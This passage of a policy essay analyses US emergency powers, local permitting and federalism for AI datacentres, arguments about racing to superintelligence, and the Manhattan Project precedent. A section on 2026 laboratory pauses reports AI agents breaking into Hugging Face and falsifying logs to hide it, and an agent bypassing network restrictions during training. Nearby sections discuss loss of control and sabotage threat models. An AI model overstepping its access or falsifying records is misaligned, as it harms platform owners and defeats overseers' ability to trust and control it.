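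This argument is about who controls the technology, so it doesn't depend on the public getting rich from AI first. It is probably the best reason for a government to prepare sites before a crisis. But the danger of losing training to other countries doesn't look immediate. The United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI figures cited by the Centre for Future Generations. The US government can also use export controls, instead of waiving domestic rules, to discourage companies from leaving.

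In Europe, the worry is dependence on the United States. The EU has only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and the Centre for Future Generations says that three American companies control more than 65% of the European cloud market. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can compel these companies to hand over data even when they store it in Europe. Faster permits would help Europe get more computing power on its own soil, but if those same companies built the datacentres in the new zones, American authorities could still demand the data. To reduce that dependence, governments would also need rules about who may own or operate the most sensitive sites.

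### Taxes and local control

The AI Now Institute's *Oppose State "Special Economic Zones"* argues that special economic zones for datacentres give corporations large tax breaks with little accountability to residents, who rarely benefit. It cites OpenAI's proposal as an example of the AI industry promoting these zones. The institute says its policy toolkit is mainly intended to stop, slow and restrict datacentre development.

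Other reports support its concern about taxes. AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) reports that one school district in Morrow County, Oregon, lost $18 million in 2024 because of tax breaks for Amazon's datacentres. Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies, found that 32 states exempt datacentres from certain taxes and that Virginia and Texas each lose close to $1 billion a year, according to the Climate and Community Institute. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025) says these incentives almost always cost state and local taxpayers a lot of revenue, although some places collect more property tax when a datacentre occupies previously undeveloped land.

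Jobs may not make up the difference. In a Harvard Kennedy School blog post about OpenAI's zones, Goetzel cites 2017 US Chamber of Commerce estimates that a typical large datacentre supported 1,688 local jobs during construction but only 157 once operating, with annual state and local taxes of about $1.1 million. Today's AI sites are much larger, so the totals will have changed, but the drop in jobs after construction is still a serious problem for a town that gives up decades of revenue. Goetzel is more hopeful than AI Now and thinks communities can use the rush to build to negotiate for research centres and training programmes. He also warns that local governments could be left with an overloaded grid and the political risk of a hurried review, and that universities could be left with a partner that turns out not to be the winner.

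The best answer to the tax objection is that a compute zone doesn't need tax breaks. The proposals from the Institute for Progress, Anthropic and the Centre for Future Generations would mainly save companies time, which may be worth more to them than a lower tax bill if expensive chips would otherwise sit idle. Local governments can even raise taxes. AI Now Institute reports that Henrico County, Virginia, increased its tax on datacentre computers from $0.40 to $2.60 per $100 of assessed value in 2025. Federal loans do put public money at risk, but that is different from taking $18 million out of one school district's budget. A state could also exclude datacentres from existing tax zones, as AI Now Institute's *Prohibit the Application of Existing Special Economic Zones to Data Center Development* recommends, and still give them faster permits.

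The objection about local control is harder to answer. Supporters say that governments can settle the main public questions when they designate a zone, then let suitable projects proceed without reopening them each time. Careful siting would help, and both Anthropic and the Centre for Future Generations want to avoid places where a datacentre would do the most harm. But when a zone is designated, residents may not know which company will come or how many gas turbines it will want. Automatic approval after 180 days would also leave residents with the consequences if an understaffed permit office couldn't finish its review in time.

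Where zones already exist, AI Now Institute's *Investigate and Improve Locally Specific Terms* suggests giving local governments full power to approve or reject datacentres, so that they can demand better terms. That would restore the local veto that the zones were supposed to remove. A county might instead negotiate before designation, agreeing to host a zone only if developers pay full taxes and accept a limit on turbines. OpenAI's version would allow some of this bargaining, because states would help create the zones. On federal land, the federal government could go ahead without the county's agreement, so the county would have much less bargaining power.

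## The view that law and local politics will hold

People who expect the barriers to survive argue that in a constitutional democracy, officials need legal authority to set a rule aside, however badly Washington wants it gone. American emergency powers are narrower than their names suggest. Each covers particular rules, belongs to a particular official and comes with conditions, and hardly any apply to zoning.

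### What the emergency powers cover

Supporters of an override most often cite the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. The president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting the need in any other way would seriously disrupt the civilian market. Title III uses loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to support firms that produce critical goods. Title I might get the imaginary developer a turbine sooner for its one-gigawatt site, and Title III might help pay for a factory that makes transformers.

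Neither title mentions zoning or air permits. A company could argue that an order under the Act displaces state law anyway, because under another section no one is liable for damages or penalties for complying with an order. A court would have to decide how far that protection extends.

President Trump's latest use of the Act shows the difference between paying for a project and permitting it. On 22 October 2026 he invoked Title III to support oil production and refining. His memo listed permitting among the bottlenecks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, but Title III provides financial incentives. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that he also waived some of Section 303's requirements, which normally include an act of Congress for spending above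 $50 million on a single shortage. So a president can waive some of the Act's limits, but doing so gives him no power over a county board.

The original Act also let the president requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The fictional officials in *AI 2027* who plan to take datacentres from trailing companies would need either a broad reading of the surviving power to allocate materials and facilities or a new law from Congress.

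Congress has to renew the Act periodically and sometimes lets it lapse. During a lapse in late 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new priority contracts until Congress acted. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but the administration evidently considers them still in force. A stopgap law may explain this, since Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that it extended various expiring authorities to 11 December. In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The restriction would be modest, because presidents can declare a national emergency fairly easily, but it doesn't suggest that Congress is eager to give them more power.

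The Institute for Progress wanted to use an emergency provision for federal environmental reviews under NEPA. The provision was in regulations written by the White House Council on Environmental Quality. It let an agency facing an emergency agree on "alternative arrangements" with the council and act before finishing the usual study. The council rescinded its regulations, including this provision, in 2025. NEPA itself has no general emergency exemption. Some agencies, including the Interior Department, have emergency clauses in their own procedures, but opponents could ask a court whether a shortage of computing power counts as an emergency. A project that needs no federal decision is not subject to NEPA.

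The Endangered Species Act has a stronger exemption. A committee of senior officials must exempt a federal action from the Act's limits if the Secretary of Defense finds that national security requires the exemption. The exemption does not cover other laws.

The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from standards for hazardous pollutants for up to two years at a time. The president has to find that national security requires it and that the technology to meet the standard isn't available. Gas turbines emit some of these pollutants, notably formaldehyde, but the developer's permit would mostly concern nitrogen oxides, which fall under other parts of the Act. The president can also exempt the federal government's own sources of pollution for a year at a time, but a private company's turbines wouldn't normally qualify.

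Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run, and utilities to make temporary connections, in wartime or in an emergency such as a sudden rise in demand. A plant that breaks an environmental rule by obeying the order has a legal defence. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, though the secretary can renew it. Repeated renewals could keep an old coal plant open for years and leave more power for a datacentre, but they wouldn't give anyone permission to build one.

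Leasing federal land helps a developer more than any of these powers. It takes the site out of local zoning and doesn't require an emergency declaration. But state environmental law may still apply. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court held that working on federal land didn't automatically exempt a mining company from a state environmental permit. Power lines and gas pipes will also often have to cross land that the federal government doesn't own.

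### Why the county has a vote

The federal government has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and these don't include a general power over land use. States have a general power to protect health, safety and welfare, and have delegated much of their authority over land to counties and cities.

Congress could still regulate the datacentre as part of interstate commerce, and a valid federal statute overrides a county ordinance. But Congress can't order county officials to carry out a federal programme, as the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997), so it couldn't tell the commissioners of Effingham County to approve a site. It would have to forbid them from blocking one, or create a federal permit to replace theirs and hire people to issue it. For air pollution, Congress chose to rely on state agencies and left them free to set stricter limits than the federal ones.

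Each of these bodies is a veto point, which means it can stop or delay a project by refusing approval. Federalism also lets a developer try elsewhere. Suppose a site needs five approvals and has a 90% chance of getting each. Its chance of getting all five is about 59%, and a developer who tries ten such sites is almost certain to succeed with at least one. If the chance of each approval falls to 50%, a single site has only a 3% chance of getting all five, and the chance that at least one of ten sites succeeds is 27%. These numbers are invented and assume that the decisions are independent, whereas in reality opponents in one county learn from those in the next. But the example shows why local politics can defeat many projects without stopping frontier training, which would take resistance that is both strong and widespread.

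### Truman and the steel mills

The leading American case on emergency power began as a labour dispute. In late 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, steelworkers and steel companies couldn't agree on a new contract. President Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, and the union put off its strike. When the board's involvement failed to produce a settlement, the union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to go on managing the mills, now on behalf of the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action.

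The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Truman's lawyers argued that almost every weapon needed steel, and that a stoppage would endanger the nation so gravely that the president had inherent power to prevent it. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government admitted that it hadn't met the conditions of the statutes that allowed seizures, and had called the Defense Production Act's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress had also considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour emergencies when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947.

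Truman also could not rely on his position as commander in chief. Black wrote that keeping labour disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

Later courts have relied more on the separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power varies with what Congress has done. It is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, because the president then has Congress's powers as well as his own. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president can rely only on his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where events may matter more than legal theory. The president's power is weakest when he acts against Congress's will, and a court can then uphold the act only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category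 because Congress had already set out other ways to take over private property.

Jackson also answered the argument that emergencies require an unwritten power. The framers knew about emergencies, he wrote, and may have suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies." Germany's Weimar Constitution let the president suspend individual rights, and governments used the power more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler had the rights suspended for good. Jackson preferred emergency powers that Congress grants in advance and can control. The Attorney General had counted 99 such powers in 1939.

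*Youngstown* is a less absolute limit on presidential power than admirers of Black's opinion sometimes suggest. Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman only because Congress had prescribed procedures for such a crisis. Where Congress hadn't, he thought the president had extensive authority in a grave emergency. So four of the nine justices, Clark and the three dissenters, were open to some inherent emergency power.

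### A presidential order against state datacentre rules

A president might declare that rivalry with China makes AI datacentres vital to national security, and order that no state or county may delay one. No statute authorises this. The order would conflict with the air permit scheme, in which Congress relied on the states and wrote its own limited exemptions. It would also conflict with the law on power lines, where Congress let federal regulators overrule states only inside designated areas. In both cases, the president would be acting against the will of Congress, which was also the weakness in Truman's position.

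Zoning is harder to classify because Congress has said so little about it. The president's lawyers would argue that this silence leaves room to act, but they would still need to show that the president has independent power over private farmland in Georgia. Truman failed to establish such power over steel mills during a war. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court used Jackson's framework to reject a presidential memorandum ordering state courts to follow an international court's judgment, even though the United States had a treaty obligation to comply. A memo citing an important national interest isn't enough to displace state law, and a president who wants to do so generally needs a statute or treaty that displaces it.

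Congress's past refusals could also count against the order. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that Congress did not enact it. The ban concerned rules for AI models rather than zoning, but if Congress refused a similar proposal for datacentres, the refusal would resemble the 1947 vote that Black cited against Truman.

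Trump's order for the Genesis Mission, a federal AI platform for scientific research, compares its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the comparison gives him no new legal authority. The commentary site CAFE objects that the US isn't at war with China and that a programme on that scale needs authorisation from Congress. The order makes the work "subject to available appropriations", so Congress still controls the money.

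Unlike Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, a presidential waiver of datacentre rules would benefit the companies involved. The steel companies had every reason to sue and could afford good lawyers, but lawsuits against a waiver would have to come from states, counties and neighbours. States, at least, have their own lawyers and an obvious interest in defending their laws.

### Rivalry and American institutions

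Whether these limits last depends partly on politics. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) argues that a country's laws and institutions affect how it competes as much as the threats it faces do. Its main example is computer chips. In 2022 the United States quickly imposed sweeping export controls on China because Congress had already given the president broad authority over exports. Subsidies for American chip plants needed new legislation, and disputes over other spending nearly kept it from passing. Democrats attached conditions on childcare and workforce diversity, while legislators from both parties tried to steer the money to their own districts.

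Bradford and colleagues therefore expect the United States to respond quickly to a Chinese breakthrough when the president can act alone, and slowly when the response needs several agencies or Congress. China's leaders can direct companies much more freely, but they also face fewer formal checks, which makes them more likely to persist with a mistake.

They consider whether the competition might change these institutions. Large reorganisations of the American government have usually followed emergencies, such as the Second World War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. They doubt that China's gradual rise creates the same urgency, though they call Trump's effort to concentrate power in the White House a major wildcard.

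Chip export controls are an imperfect guide to datacentre policy. Bradford and colleagues describe powers divided within the national government, but a datacentre developer also faces states and counties, which strengthens their case. *Techno-Federalism* (2025) includes local government by treating the AI race as an interplay of central, local and market power. Lobbying, however, weakens the case. Chip companies lobbied against export controls because they wanted to keep selling to China, so their influence held the government back. AI companies want faster permits, so their influence adds to the pressure from rivalry.

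Another forecast, known as "soft nationalization", is that the government will gradually gain control of AI. Its proponents think a single national project is unlikely because the companies are enormous, the legal fight would be severe and officials believe that private competition keeps America ahead. Officials would instead add controls one at a time as their security concerns grew. They might begin with reporting requirements and government contracts, then place inspectors inside the labs and require approval for large training runs, and eventually demand seats on company boards, with full public ownership as a last resort.

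If that is right, government control will come more gradually than in Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project, and the first big changes may be new rules on AI companies rather than the removal of old ones. But gradual control is also harder for courts to police. Truman's seizure of the steel mills was a single act that a judge could stop, whereas opponents would have no single act to challenge if control came through many contracts, loans and inspections, each with some plausible basis in law. Companies that accept more supervision may also ask for help with permits in return.

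### Legislation, non-enforcement and delay

Congress can remove many of these barriers. Black said in *Youngstown* that Congress could authorise the taking of private property for public use, and Jackson thought a seizure under such a law would have "the strongest of presumptions" in its favour in court. Congress could also bar states from blocking certain datacentres or exempt the sites from federal reviews, and it has granted security projects such waivers before.

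So the institutional case depends on Congress being slow or unwilling, and for now it is slow. When The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) appeared on 29 October 2026, permitting legislation, the defence bill, the farm bill and government funding were all still waiting for the session after the November elections. Members of Congress also represent the places where the datacentres would go. A real scare could change their minds in weeks, and a statute would survive legal challenges that would defeat an executive order.

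Officials can also stop enforcing a rule without changing it. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts generally won't review an agency's decision not to bring an enforcement case. But a federal agency's restraint doesn't bind the state or stop residents from suing, as in the litigation over xAI's gas turbines. It also doesn't bind the next administration, which usually has five years from a violation to seek civil penalties. A company spending tens of billions of dollars on a site might find a promise of non-enforcement useful, but its lenders would probably want a stronger guarantee.

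Delay is the most serious problem for people who count on the courts. The Supreme Court decided *Youngstown* very quickly, 55 days after the seizure, but the government kept the mills until then because an appeals court had suspended the first judge's order. An ordinary permit case can take years, while a frontier training run takes months. A court that rules after the run has finished can shut down the turbines or impose a fine, but the company will already have its model.

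Opponents can ask for a preliminary injunction to stop work while the case continues, but they have to show that they will probably win and that waiting would do them irreparable harm. The judge also weighs the public interest, and national security can count heavily in that decision. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training because the need for realistic exercises outweighed the possible harm to whales and to the people who study them.

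This makes local approvals a stronger barrier than the lawsuits that follow them. A county that refuses to rezone farmland stops construction before it starts, and the developer has to go to court. If an override removes the county's vote, the neighbours have to sue, and the developer can keep building unless they win an injunction.

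## The view that racing defeats its own purpose

Critics of racing argue that hurrying to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, makes a country less safe even if it finishes first.

### The argument from the racers' own premises

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions they share with people who want to race, such as Aschenbrenner. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to cancel out even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments act rationally to protect their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that nobody has much reason to race without them. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up, and a rival that saw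 no military value in superintelligence wouldn't be racing for it.

If China learned that an American project was close to success, it would, on these assumptions, expect to lose its deterrent and be at America's mercy. It could attack the datacentres or chip plants first, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, gambling that Washington wouldn't respond to a limited strike with nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely when a rival can monitor its construction, energy use, supply chains and researchers. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

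China could also steal the model. The Institute for Progress proposes tighter security to prevent this, but Katzke and Futerman think security creates a dilemma, because a rival that can steal the model keeps pace at America's expense, while one that can't has more reason to attack.

A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI system it had built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the chance that it would fail, but they argue that if the racers' premises are true, failure would be both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every other military could also defeat its owner's. Its advantage would be decisive only if its abilities grew faster than rivals could respond, which would leave its makers very little time to develop and test ways of controlling it. Racing would shorten that time further and draw researchers away from work on control.

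Even a fully controlled superintelligence would be dangerous at home. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled it would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of the country that the country had over its rivals. A coup would become much easier, and Congress and the courts might have no practical way to prevent one. Many advocates of racing want the United States to win so that liberal democracy survives. Katzke and Futerman reply that a race is a poor way to protect democracy because it would produce the most powerful technology in history quickly, in secret and without public input.

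This argument works well against Aschenbrenner because he accepts its premises. It has much less force against a county that wants tax revenue from Amazon, or an official who wants American companies to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman say that most American policymakers want a general technological lead, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. So a person could accept their argument and still support quicker permits for datacentres. But the same datacentres can serve both purposes, so a government that clears sites for commercial AI will also have cleared them for a race, if a later president wants one.

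### Defeat, war and sabotage

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also warn of war and loss of control in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The third risk is defeat, since at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. If Washington provokes a race that China wasn't running, it creates a chance of losing that didn't exist before.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. An attack might not destroy the other side's programme, and it's hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless computing. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than let the balance of power shift. The researchers think a government might take that risk again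 if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to end in war.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) instead expect that China would sabotage an American Manhattan Project for AI. They imagine the project using the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a desert compound, which satellites could easily find. China could begin by spying on the project, then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with the model or its training data. Hackers might quietly spoil a training run, which would be hard to prove because training runs often go wrong anyway. If that failed, China could attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the datacentre. Burying the site would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction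 and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it could be stable because each side would know that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage. Neither would try, and superintelligence would arrive later. But a government can detect an incoming missile more easily than it can tell how close its rival is to superintelligence or whether a cyberattack did lasting damage. If it guesses wrong, it may strike too late or escalate for no reason.

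In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) conclude that a US national project and a world that relied on threats of sabotage would both carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI development.

If any of this is right, the special compute zones in the Institute for Progress plan have a weakness, because a few 5-gigawatt clusters would be easier to find and disable than the same chips spread over dozens of sites. Hendrycks and colleagues don't object to building large datacentres, but they would put them far from cities, so that an attack on one wouldn't kill many people, and open them to some form of inspection. They also want the United States to make more chips at home and to compete hard in ordinary commercial and military AI.

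### Two payoff matrices

Whether rivals can avoid a race depends partly on what kind of game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other will, and races only because it fears the other won't. The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave.

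The matrix below uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers, ordered to fit their description of the game. State A's payoff comes first in each pair, and higher numbers are better.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 10 by restraining too and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A should therefore do whatever it expects B to do, and the same is true for B, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

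The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if each state values being the only one with superintelligence at 12 instead of 2 and the other payoffs stay the same.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. They both race and get 1, although they could each have had 10.

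The disagreement is over whether a government would prefer mutual restraint or sole possession of superintelligence. The dangers described in *The Manhattan Trap* are reasons to put a low value on sole possession. A leader who thinks those dangers are remote will value it highly, and one such leader is enough to start a race. If B values sole possession at 12 and A values it at 2, B will race whatever A does, and A will race because it expects B to.

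Even in the stag hunt, A needs some confidence in B. If B restrains with probability p, A can expect 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Restraint is better when p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. This fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

In another, much less encouraging example from the paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too.

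The required confidence differs so much because losing the race is only slightly worse than running it in the matrix, whereas in the China example losing is a catastrophe and racing usually turns out fine. If American officials thought the total danger from racing, including war and a coup, was 50%, they would need to be only a little over 50% confident in China. The less dangerous officials think the race is, the better the inspections have to be, and experts disagree sharply about how dangerous it is.

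### The racers' reply

Supporters of racing answer that if nobody can verify a promise to stop, whoever breaks it will take the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a national race but accept this objection. They argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would prohibit, such as hacking. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would continue its own work.

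Aschenbrenner adds that a country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in this plan. China would have to hold off from attacking while the United States finished, then accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. A government that has spent years telling its citizens that it must win will also struggle to explain why it is slowing down.

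The reply about verification is stronger. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that they learn its other military secrets. This is hardest when the civilian and military versions of a technology look alike and are both widely used, which makes a treaty on AI in general unlikely to work.

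Katzke and Futerman think a treaty limited to superintelligence could succeed, because for now building it would require enormous datacentres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring features on the chips could provide more evidence. States could also keep their largest training clusters separate from military computers, so that inspectors of the clusters would learn little about the military systems.

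This is plausible for checking a site's size but less so for checking its purpose. Satellites can show that a datacentre draws 2 gigawatts, but they can't show whether its operators are training a better coding assistant or trying to build superintelligence, and there may be no clear line between the two. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check than a ban on superintelligence, but it would also restrict ordinary commercial models. Even that limit might not last, as Erdil and Besiroglu argued. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make violations harder to spot.

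Some ways of removing permit barriers would also make verification harder. Foreign governments can read the same public permit records that Epoch AI uses. If environmental studies of classified projects were secret, as the Institute for Progress has suggested, China would have less reason to believe an American promise of restraint.

Rendall and colleagues' more basic objection to the racers' reply is that China may not be racing. China doesn't publicly talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and they point out that much of the lobbying for a race comes from American technology companies. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under licence. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China could start racing if it believes the United States is. China's public silence is also weak evidence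 against a secret programme. If the two governments can't agree on limits, they think the United States should share its safety research anyway, just as it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side gained from the other's accidents.

### The laboratories' pauses in 2026

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and then falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on hold until 28 August, according to the company's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security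 efforts* (2026) says that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then argued for a wider slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

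On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during a training run. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A week later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

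These companies stopped despite fierce competition, which counts against the idea that racing is always the best move. But they stopped after accidents in their own systems, and each can restart whenever it chooses. A few weeks' delay is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence. The pauses suggest that developers fear losing control, but they are weaker evidence that rival governments could restrain each other for years.

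### Washington and Beijing

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the American and Chinese governments said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

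Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were severe enough to share. Cooperating with a rival would therefore require more domestic regulation of AI models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship allowed. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

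Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that on 10 November his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas datacentres. China threatened countermeasures.

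Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The incident channel was still only an agreement in principle, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, describes its scope and operation as unclear.

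The next day, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, in which the United States "must stay ahead". That is probably why the two countries could agree, since neither has to train a smaller model, or train one later, to keep humans involved in those decisions.

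Trump told reporters after the trip that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. The case for racing starts from this premise, and a president who believes it may well prefer sole possession of the technology to mutual restraint. But he also calls the technology "almost completely good", so he doesn't seem to share the fears that would make the same premise a reason to stop.

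Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, sounded more worried. In an essay on 22 November, he wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence before 2027.

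## What the Manhattan Project shows

The Manhattan Project is the usual precedent for the idea that a frightened government can push obstacles aside. Although it is known for its physics, it was mostly a construction job, which makes it a fairer comparison for datacentres than it might seem. In late 1942 the bomb existed largely on paper. Within 22 months the project had 125,310 active employees, according to Restricted Data (2013), a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein. It had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. In another post, Wellerstein calculates that 63% of this went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Army enriched uranium, and 21% to Hanford, Washington, where it made plutonium.

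The Congressional Research Service (2009) puts the Manhattan Project's total cost at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP and 1% of the federal budget, so the project was only a small part of the war economy.

### Land, supplies and electricity

The Army got its land under the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, which let the Secretary of War condemn, or compulsorily purchase, any property he thought necessary for the war. The government could take possession first and settle the price later. In *United States v. 23.263 Acres of Land*, a ruling on a different wartime site, Bowen (1942) noted that the judge's remaining task was to work out fair compensation.

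On 23 February 1943 the government asked a federal court for 193,833 acres around Hanford and received possession the same day. The Office of the Chief of Engineers' *Basic Data on Hanford Engineer Works* (1943) explains that the Army chose condemnation for its speed, before trying to agree prices with the owners. About 1,500 people lived in the area. Schroeder's *Displacement at Hanford* recounts that residents received letters on 6 March, eleven days after the government took possession, and had 30 days to leave. The Army also barred the Tribes who had always used the land from returning to it, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*.

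At Oak Ridge the court granted immediate possession of about 56,200 acres in October 1942, and the first owners had to start leaving in mid-November. They organised, complained to the newspapers and demanded jury trials. The first jury awarded $22,000 for land that the War Department had valued at $15,000. In August 1943 a House subcommittee began investigating claims that officials had coerced and underpaid the owners, and it later sent the department ten recommendations on appraisals. In the Army's own history, the Manhattan District (1947) denies that anyone knowingly coerced the owners, but it also reports that a review by local appraisers raised the valuations in contested cases by about 15%.

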